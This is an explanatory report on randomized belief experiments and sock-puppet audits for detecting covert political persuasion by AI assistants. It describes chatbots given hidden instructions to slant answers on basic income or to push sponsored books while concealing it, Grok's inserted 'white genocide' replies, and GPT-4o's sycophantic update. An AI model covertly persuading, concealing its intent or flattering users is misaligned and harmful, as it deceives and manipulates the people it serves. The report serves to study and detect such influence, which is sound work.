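# Randomized and sock-puppet tests for persuasion in live AI assistants

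## What the two kinds of test measure

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every week, and some of them ask about politics. The company behind an assistant can change how it answers all its users at once by retraining the model or rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. Researchers use two kinds of test to study whether such a change moves opinion. In a belief experiment, they randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant and then compare the users' beliefs, as measured by a survey or by their behavior. In an answer audit, they question the assistant themselves, often through sock puppets (researcher-run accounts that pose as ordinary users), and study its answers. Only the belief experiment measures what people believe, and it can be done without the researchers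 reading the assistant's answers.

On May 14, 2025, a badly made change of this kind led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to tell users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got an answer on the same subject when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded in an interview carried by Newsday (2025) that someone had hard-coded the response and done it badly. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish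 Grok's prompts from then on.

People caught this within hours because Grok's remarks had nothing to do with the questions and appeared in public, where strangers could compare notes. Suppose the change had only altered answers about South African land policy in private chats, giving one side four paragraphs and the other a sentence. Each user would have seen one plausible answer and had nothing to compare it with. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also start from the Grok episode and argue that a chatbot that merely favored some sources or arguments over others might shift views without users noticing.

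### From a slanted answer to a changed population

A slanted answer changes public opinion only if four things happen. The assistant must give the answer, some users must receive it (researchers call this exposure), some of those users must change their minds, and the changes must add up across the population rather than fade or cancel out. These effects multiply, so a small effect at any step makes the total small. As an invented example, suppose one user in ten asks a question that draws the slanted answer, and three in a hundred of those users switch sides. Then three users in a thousand have switched, and none of them would think it worth reporting. In a user base of 100 million, that is 300,000 people.

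Exposure is the easiest link to forget. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, of American conversations in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of them concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who bring up politics at some point in a month is probably a good deal higher. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and says that getting someone's attention is harder.

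The two kinds of test cover different stretches of this chain.

| Link | Answer audit | Belief experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a slanted answer | Visible, for the questions the researchers ask | Invisible, unless researchers also read the conversations |
| Users receive it | Invisible | Part of the result, but separable only with usage records |
| Some of them change their minds | Invisible | Visible, as an average over the group |
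| The changes add up | Invisible | Visible for the users in the test; a matter of extrapolation for everyone else |

A belief experiment therefore yields one number for several links combined. If the number is zero, the assistant may have said nothing slanted, few users may have seen the slanted answers, or those who saw them may not have been persuaded. An audit tests only the assistant's answers. Velez and colleagues see this as its strength, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can find it. But an audit does not show whether a slanted answer reaches millions of users or none.

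The wording of answers is not enough to predict their effect on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, counted the manipulative cues in its messages, and measured whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed. The number of fact-checkable claims is a better predictor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 groups of conversations, some with AI persuaders and some with human ones, and found that the average number of these claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. An auditor could count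 such claims, but would not have known to do so without studies that measured changes in people's views. The persuaders were also arguing a case at length, unlike an assistant answering a passing question about land policy.

### Persuasion, manipulation and covert persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation, the harmful kind, bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Simon uses "persuasion" only for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. The broad definition suits measurement better, because a survey can show that someone changed their mind but not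 how it happened.

Philosophers have not settled what makes an influence manipulative. One proposal is that the influence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that manipulation often operates covertly, but that does not mean it always does. Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses rationality, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) tests against cases. A chatbot that guilt-trips someone into giving to charity fits this proposal well. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative too, yet they do not seem to bypass reason. We also accept most of what other people tell us without conscious reasoning, but that hardly makes testimony manipulative.

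Tests of live assistants can avoid most of this dispute by focusing on disclosure. Covert persuasion is an undisclosed attempt by the assistant to change a user's view, and it may consist entirely of true statements. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which concerns a discontinued field experiment with persuasive chatbots, treats a deployment as covert when users get no reliable disclosure of automation or intent. People who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, so for assistants the only question is whether the intent is hidden.

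Auditors cannot see intent in a transcript, so they look for one-sided answers, meaning answers to a contested question that give the case for one position only, or give it much more fully than the others. Such answers are weak evidence of intent to persuade, since the user may have asked for a speech in favor of rent control, or the slant may have come from the training data without anyone wanting it. Auditors could also miss a patient campaign that keeps every answer passably balanced but always ends with the same side's argument.

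User complaints will not reveal covert persuasion, because most people do not know when it is happening to them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book from a catalog in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push those titles and conceal that it was doing so, 40.7% of participants picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. Even when asked directly, only 14.6% of the people who used the concealing chatbot reported any bias, and fewer would probably complain unprompted. People are also bad at spotting falsehoods. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt they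 had been lied to.

### From housing testers to sock puppets

Discrimination researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A family that a landlord turns away seldom learns whether a different family would have got the apartment. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study, in which testers who match in everything but race approach the same landlord and researchers compare how each is treated. Researchers who study hiring adapted the method by sending employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names that suggest the applicant's race, such as Emily or Lakisha. Résumés allow a closer comparison because they can be identical except for the name, while two human testers always differ in more than race.

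In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Two of their cases differ in much the same way as Grok and the hypothetical, subtler assistant. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, and ranked its own flights first. Agents noticed because the top flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Years later, Google put its own health pages at the top of its search results. A worried patient might be just as satisfied with those pages as with the Mayo Clinic's, and so have no reason to object. Sandvig and colleagues argued that one odd result can have many possible causes, and that some problems can be found only through a systematic statistical investigation.

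Sandvig and colleagues described five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm, if the company lets them, though the code alone rarely shows what a system will do with real data. A noninvasive user audit gathers ordinary users' reports or records of what they saw. It doesn't disturb the platform, but it relies on memory and cannot separate one cause from another. A scraping audit sends the platform repeated automated queries, sometimes through an API (the programming interface for developers), without pretending to be a user. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, and the researchers decide who each one appears to be. A crowdsourced audit uses paid people instead of programs. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, largely because they feared that fake accounts would violate American computer-misuse law. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues,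 2021), a later overview that Sandvig co-wrote, adds that the content algorithms select is hard to study because it keeps changing.

An answer audit of an AI assistant usually uses scraping or sock puppets. Each sock puppet has a persona, a fixed identity with its own views and behavior. Two puppets that ask the same questions under different personas repeat the Emily and Lakisha test on a machine. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas an audit of an assistant examines one company, which may well object to it.

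### Random assignment, control groups and the standard deviation

The coin toss serves the same purpose in a belief experiment, but there it assigns people to groups. If chance decides who gets a new model, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If a company instead offered the model to whoever wanted it, and those users turned out to favor a carbon tax more than everyone else, that would prove little, because people who rush to try new software may have favored the tax already. In the randomized experiment, the users who keep the old model, or get something neutral, are the control group. News and second thoughts change their views as much as the other group's, so the difference between the groups at the end is the effect of the new model, plus or minus a chance error that shrinks as the groups grow.

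Surveys use different scales, so researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare them. The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average; when the spread is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used for views on a universal basic income, one SD was roughly 1.4 points, so an effect of 0.36 SD was about half a point. With a bell-shaped spread, that would move a person from the middle of the ranking past 14 of every 100 others. An effect of 0.034 SD is about 0.05 points and would move the same person past one or two. An average shift of 0.05 points could mean that everyone shifted by that amount, or that one person in twenty shifted by a full point and the rest did not move.

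Much of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, a simple kind of belief experiment in which people are paid to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The effects are large. In a study that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, more than 42,000 people in Britain argued about politics with 19 language models, and by Simon's account their attitudes moved around 10 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, attribute about half of the explainable variation to the density of checkable claims, and report that the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. It beat elite debaters, including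 four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its lead over debaters whom the researchers had since coached disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. Five to ten months later the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behavior, such as signing a petition.

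In all these studies, the researchers made sure that the chatbot argued and that the participant stayed to listen, for a median of 14 minutes in the contest with the debaters. The studies therefore measured how much exposure changes people's views, but not how often people using an assistant for their own purposes would be exposed. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion in everyday use for eight weeks and measured an effect about a tenth as large as that of one overt conversation.

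## Giving users different model versions at random and holding some back

In an experiment on how an assistant in everyday use affects people's beliefs, users talk about whatever they like, and the researchers control only which version each person gets. Most of the design work goes into keeping the groups comparable for weeks or months while their members follow the news, try other chatbots and talk to each other.

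### Choosing what to vary

Researchers call each version of the assistant a model variant. Two variants should differ in one known way, because otherwise researchers can't tell which difference changed users' opinions. The main things they can vary are the hidden instructions, the trained weights, the sources the assistant searches and its memory of past conversations.

Hidden instructions are the easiest to change. Velez and colleagues added one paragraph, headed "Private confidential goals," to the system prompt of their persuading variant. In it, they instructed the assistant to argue one side on universal basic income (UBI) when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation. Their platform could also have varied which sources the assistant retrieved. They didn't test this, but they think biased sources might have a larger effect than their prompt did. The effects of new weights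 are the hardest to isolate, since retraining can change a model's tone, response length, knowledge and opinions at once.

Chatbot versions meant to differ only in memory can also differ in other ways. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One variant kept no information between sessions, a second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a long survey that the participant had filled in beforehand. After the first session, people using the second variant were already less inclined to take its advice than people using the first, although there were no earlier conversations to summarize yet. This was probably because the second variant's system prompt also contained instructions on how to personalize. The researchers had therefore varied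 both memory and the prompt, which they noticed only because they took a measurement on the first day.

### Assigning people and measuring their views

Variants should be randomly assigned to people rather than to conversations. People's opinions carry over from one conversation to the next, and an assistant with memory may bring up what it learned earlier. If each conversation were randomized separately, nearly everyone would soon have talked to both variants, and nobody could trace a change in belief to either one. The effects last long enough for this to matter. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later.

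Experience with one task can also distort the next. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on teaching people to work with AI, the treated group had a frustrating first task and started the second with beliefs about AI 0.34 SD lower than the control group's. Its beliefs then improved more steeply, which could have been mistaken for a benefit of the training but was probably a recovery. The researchers first measured beliefs after the first task, so the treatment could already have affected every measurement they had.

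A sound design therefore starts with a survey before random assignment. Velez and colleagues used theirs to sort 3,160 people into 158 blocks of 20 who were alike in their views on UBI, their trust in the platform and how much they used it. Within each block, they randomly assigned nine people to the persuading variant, seven to the ordinary one, and four to the ordinary one followed by an openly persuasive conversation. Sorting people first makes it unlikely that one group ends up with most of the UBI supporters by chance.

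Each person's assignment then has to stay fixed across devices. Participants in the eight-week experiment could switch between two underlying models, but the same secret instruction applied to both, and the researchers did not edit it once the treatment had begun. Partway through, they gave every group a news story and suggested conversation topics, so these additions could not by themselves create differences between the groups.

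The survey should ask users what they think about the world, not about the assistant. Asking "Has the assistant changed your mind about basic income?" would prompt people to look for persuasion, which most people are bad at noticing anyway. Velez and colleagues asked every group each week whether the government should provide a basic income, along with questions about other policies. Sending the survey by email or text also helps, because a questionnaire that appears only inside the assistant will miss people who have stopped using it, possibly because of what it told them.

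### Comparing groups by their original assignment

By the final survey, many people in the persuading group will never have received any persuasion. In the eight-week experiment, the assistant never mentioned UBI to 40% of them. Dropping these people and comparing only the exposed ones with the control group would undo the randomization. The exposed people had brought up jobs, money or automation, and such people may have been changing their minds about UBI anyway.

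The standard solution is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to a variant and everyone assigned to the comparison, whether or not they were exposed. This effect is small because it includes people who barely opened the app or talked only about recipes, but it estimates what would happen if a company made the same change for a whole population of similar users.

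Researchers who want to know how strongly the persuasion affected the people it reached can estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people who were exposed because of their assignment. The calculation is a division:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (share exposed in the variant group − share exposed in the comparison group)

The method can be explained with three kinds of user. Some would hear the argument from either variant because they ask for it, some would hear it from neither because they only want help with spreadsheets, and the rest, the compliers, hear it only if they get the persuading variant. If assignment changes nothing for the first two kinds, the whole intent-to-treat effect must come from the compliers, and dividing it by their share of the group gives the average effect on them. In the eight-week experiment, assignment raised the share of people who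 heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so an intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD.

This reasoning assumes both monotonicity and the exclusion restriction. Monotonicity means that nobody hears the argument only when assigned to the ordinary variant, which is usually plausible. The exclusion restriction is harder to satisfy because it requires that assignment affect beliefs only through exposure as the researchers have counted it. For example, the persuading variant might also give slightly more pessimistic answers about wages in conversations that never mention UBI. Those conversations might change the beliefs of people counted as unexposed, and the division would wrongly attribute that change to the compliers. With a retrained model, the restriction is very unlikely to hold, because every answer may have changed and no user is unexposed. Researchers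 can then report only the intent-to-treat effect.

A complier effect also lumps together everyone who was exposed, whether they heard the argument once or ten times. It describes only compliers, who may be easier or harder to persuade than people who never discuss the economy with a chatbot.

### Planted slants and ordinary updates

In a belief experiment, researchers can compare a deliberately slanted variant with an ordinary one, or compare two ordinary releases. A deliberate slant is much easier to study because the researchers know its topic and direction, so they can ask users about that topic and measure how far they move toward the side the assistant argued. The result shows how much a company could influence beliefs if it tried. Comparing ordinary releases can reveal influence the company never intended, but researchers don't know which issues to check, so they have to ask about many,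 and some differences will appear by chance.

Technology companies already use A/B tests for ordinary updates, giving the new version to a small random group of users before the full release. In April 2025, one of these tests failed to stop OpenAI from releasing a seriously flawed update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The users who got the update in the test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it to everyone on April 24 and 25. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

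According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these measured sycophancy in enough detail, and no other test before release tracked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users responded positively.

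The problem was the outcome OpenAI measured, not the randomization. It compared the groups on whether people liked the model, and people did like it. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An A/B test of this sort would also miss persuasion, because a user who has been won over by a one-sided answer may give it a thumbs-up and keep using the assistant.

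OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, promising to let behavioral problems block a launch, and planning an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. Volunteers may well notice strange behavior, but they cannot replace a randomly assigned group.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured beliefs in *DeliberationBench*. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The travel group mattered because half of the topics were about chatbots, and talking to a chatbot about anything might change someone's views on those.

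The models shifted views relative to the travel group, but by less than models do when researchers tell them to persuade. To judge whether this influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats.

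The six models did not differ significantly overall. The difference on one topic, emissions targets, had a p-value of 0.01, but with 12 topics, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine. These results do not show that the models were interchangeable. If the participants divided evenly, only about 43 people discussed a given topic with a given model, which is enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The conversations were also on assigned topics, as in other survey experiments, and lasted ten minutes on average.

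The study also shows two kinds of effect that comparing one release with another can miss. All six models shifted people's views by similar amounts, so an experiment that compared GPT-5 with Claude and left out the travel group would have found little or no difference. Comparing averages can also miss polarization, because an assistant that agreed with everyone might push people on the left further left and people on the right further right, leaving the average unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread of views on American political issues grew by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the chats, whereas the deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.13. The increase was not clearly greater than in the travel group, so the evidence for it is weak.

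### Holdout groups and slow effects

A holdout group is a control group of randomly chosen users who stay on the old or unmodified version while others get the change. It can last for months or years, which matters for an assistant that changes in small steps. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Suppose an assistant got five updates in a year, and each shifted users' opinion on immigration by 0.02 SD in the same direction. A test of any one update would probably miss the shift. But if the shifts added up, users kept on the original version all year would differ from everyone else by 0.10 SD by the end.

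Some effects may also take time to develop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up on a 2024 experiment in which one group used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. That group reported more attachment to the AI but no measurable rise in dependency. Because five weeks might have been too short, the researchers returned to the participants a year later to examine which people had developed problematic use. The follow-up is a poor substitute for a holdout group because nobody kept the two groups apart during that year.

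Changes over time can also be mistaken for effects of the chatbot. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, whichever variant they had. By the end they were also more willing to say that sharing intimate information with an AI is acceptable. The researchers attribute most of this to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so there was no random comparison to separate exposure from other causes, such as growing used to the questions. There were few differences between variants. After the study, for instance, people whose chatbot had their survey answers were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot forgot everything. The researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of 0.30 SD, so they could easily have missed smaller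 effects of memory.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) separates the effects of repetition from those of time. The researchers studied people who talked to an AI for a month and others who had a single exposure and answered the questions about AI consciousness a month later.

The longest-running precedent comes from social media. When Twitter introduced a personalized feed in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of its users worldwide, who kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed in reverse chronological order. Four years later, when this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues compared it with a sample of 4% of the other accounts, all of which had the personalized feed (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021).

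They measured exposure by counting, for each party, how many users in each group had seen at least one tweet by its legislators between April and August 2020, and they adjusted for the size of the groups. Zero amplification means the party reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means it reached twice as large a share of the personalized group as of the other. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right was amplified more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries, with no significant difference in Germany. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

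Nobody asked the users what they believed, so the study does not show that the feed moved anyone to the right. An AI company could copy the study fairly easily by comparing the answers its holdout group receives with those everyone else receives. Surveying both groups would also test whether the answers changed their beliefs. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that experiments run by platforms give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but are rare and depend on the platform's willingness.

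### Choosing a baseline

The people in the holdout group have to use something, or nothing, and the choice determines what the experiment measures.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference measures | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | The effect of the update | Any slant that both models share |
| A neutral model | The effect of departing from neutrality | Any effect of using an assistant at all |
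| No assistant | The effect of having the assistant | Which feature is responsible |

For a company about to release an update, the previous model is the natural comparison and the cheapest. A neutral model is better for finding a slant that the previous model already had, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and on topics like abortion or gun control some people will object to that decision. A comparison group with no assistant avoids this dispute, but the measured effect then depends on whether its members turn to a newspaper, a search engine or a relative instead.

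*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used several baselines. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Comparing the sycophantic group with the neutral group isolates the effect of sycophancy. The comparison with the group that had no AI is harder to interpret. That group only filled in surveys at the start and end, so any difference could come from the AI or from spending 12 sessions dwelling on personal problems.

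Experiments that Meta and outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election show how much a result depends on the baseline. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved randomly chosen users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The chronological feed considerably changed what people saw, with more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but it did not significantly change polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

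Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but showed some users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Participants took two surveys before the three-month treatment and three during it. Among 23,377 users, posts from like-minded sources averaged 36.2% of the total in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group. The treatment had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. A third experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. It included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and also found no detectable effects.

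All three experiments took something away from people who had already been exposed to it, in many cases for years, so the results are less reassuring than they look. Nyhan and colleagues point out that their design cannot measure how earlier Facebook use had affected people's beliefs, and they call for longer experiments or experiments on new users. They chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it seemed ethically worse, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

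An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that this worry is justified. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. They did not need the company's help because X let users choose between the two. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. When these people switched to the algorithmic feed, their views on policy and current events became 0.12 SD more conservative than those of similar users who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other participants, who had been using it.

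The researchers have a good explanation. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so their chronological feed still differed from what it would have been without the algorithm. However, although chance decided who switched, people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who had chosen the chronological one may be easier to influence for some other reason.

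An assistant's memory or a user's own beliefs could preserve past influence in a similar way. If people moved from a slanted assistant to a neutral one and showed no change, that would not prove the slant had been harmless. To find out, a company should set aside the holdout group before it changes the assistant, or assign new users to different versions at sign-up.

The academics who worked with Meta also tested a baseline of no platform at all. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). It is hard to imagine a similar experiment lasting more than a few weeks with an assistant that people rely on for work.

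### What spoils the comparison

If people in both groups also ask a rival chatbot about politics, part of what they hear is the same and the difference between the groups shrinks. The problem is worse if one group uses rivals more than the other, because the experiment then partly compares one company's product with another's. Iyer reports that this happened in Meta's feed experiment, where people on the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Velez and colleagues tried to keep participants on their platform by making it easy to switch. They asked those who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, which the new platform then used. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. These measures probably worked, but they made people's use of the platform a little less natural.

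Users also talk to each other. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which Facebook randomly showed messages encouraging people to vote. The messages got about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Some of those friends had not received the message themselves, so their extra votes raised turnout in the control group and would make the message look less effective in a simple comparison. Huszár and colleagues expected a similar bias on Twitter, where people in the holdout group saw posts that users of the personalized feed had shared.

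*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that when a feed algorithm rewards some kinds of post, people write more of them, and these then appear in chronological feeds too. Conversations with an assistant are private, which limits this kind of spillover, but people paste answers into group chats and repeat them in conversation. Researchers could assign whole households or towns to one variant, which would keep most of this sharing within a group but leave far fewer units to compare.

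Dropout is harmless only if it is similar in each group. For example, two groups of 100 people might each be split evenly over a new tax. If one group gets an assistant that favors the tax, and this annoys ten opponents into quitting, 50 of the remaining 90 people support the tax. Support appears to have risen from 50% to 56%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore compare response rates between groups. In the eight-week experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% of the people who had started, with no significant difference between groups, which makes it less worrying that they analyzed only those who finished all five days. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 22.7% of the people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. They checked this gap and concluded that it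 could not explain their results.

Equal response rates are not quite enough, because one group could lose supporters while the other loses the same number of opponents. Velez and colleagues also checked who had stayed in each group and found the same kinds of people in both.

A long holdout is also difficult because the two versions will not stay the same. AI companies retire old models. Even a model that stays online becomes outdated, and users kept on it may form different opinions simply because it lacks recent news. Companies also change models without renaming them. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside researcher using "GPT-4o" as a fixed baseline that week would have had a different model by the weekend. In Twitter's holdout, the personalized feed kept changing, partly because the company used differences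 between the two groups to improve it.

Meta's experiments had this problem too. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, many of them at unknown times. The ordinary feed was the control condition in the study by Guess and colleagues, who found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in it than in the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The emergency changes may therefore account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

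The random comparison was valid for those three months, but it compared a chronological feed with an emergency feed, and many readers took it as a result about Facebook's normal one. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could make its product look better by changing it while researchers are studying it, though they do not accuse Meta of having done so. They propose that platforms disclose major changes to their algorithms. A holdout test of an assistant would likewise need a dated record of every change to the model, its prompt and its sources, for both groups.

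## The eight-week test of a covertly persuading chatbot

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues put a slanted assistant into everyday use and measured its effect on users' opinions. They built their own chatbot platform because outsiders cannot rewrite the hidden instructions of ChatGPT or Claude. The platform had web search, file uploads, image generation and a voice mode, and it ran on phones and computers.

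The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, completed the first survey and enrolled. Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it before anything changed. They received small payments for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

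On August 4, Velez and colleagues randomly split the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant that covertly argued against their view of UBI, or for a randomly chosen side if they had no view. Supporters of UBI outnumbered opponents, so this assistant argued against the policy to 903 people and for it to 519. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, had the unmodified assistant, and the group of 632 would also have one openly persuasive chat at the end.

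The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat talk of jobs, taxes or automation as an opening and to add only a sentence or two for or against UBI. A second model checked the reply, and if a closing paragraph about UBI seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy topic for covert persuasion. Many Americans have not made up their minds about it, and everyday talk about work and money offers many chances to bring it up. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a nonprofit that has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

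The final survey, which opened on September 27, asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Participants answered these questions, had a short chat with a chatbot inside the survey, and answered them again. The chatbot argued against the 632's views of UBI and talked with everyone else about autumn. This let Velez and colleagues compare eight weeks of covert persuasion with a standard survey experiment on people from the same sample.

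### A small effect and a large one

| | Eight covert weeks | One overt chat |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on the $1,500 question, scored yes or no | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Rise in ratings of "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in ratings of "biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |
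| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the side the assistant argued for. Velez and colleagues registered that test before collecting any outcome data, and it is suitable when a prediction has a clear direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05. The covert group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the estimates did not grow over time.

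The overt chat clearly had an effect, but "ten times larger" is only a rough description of the gap. The interval for the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion runs from no effect to about a fifth of the overt effect.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

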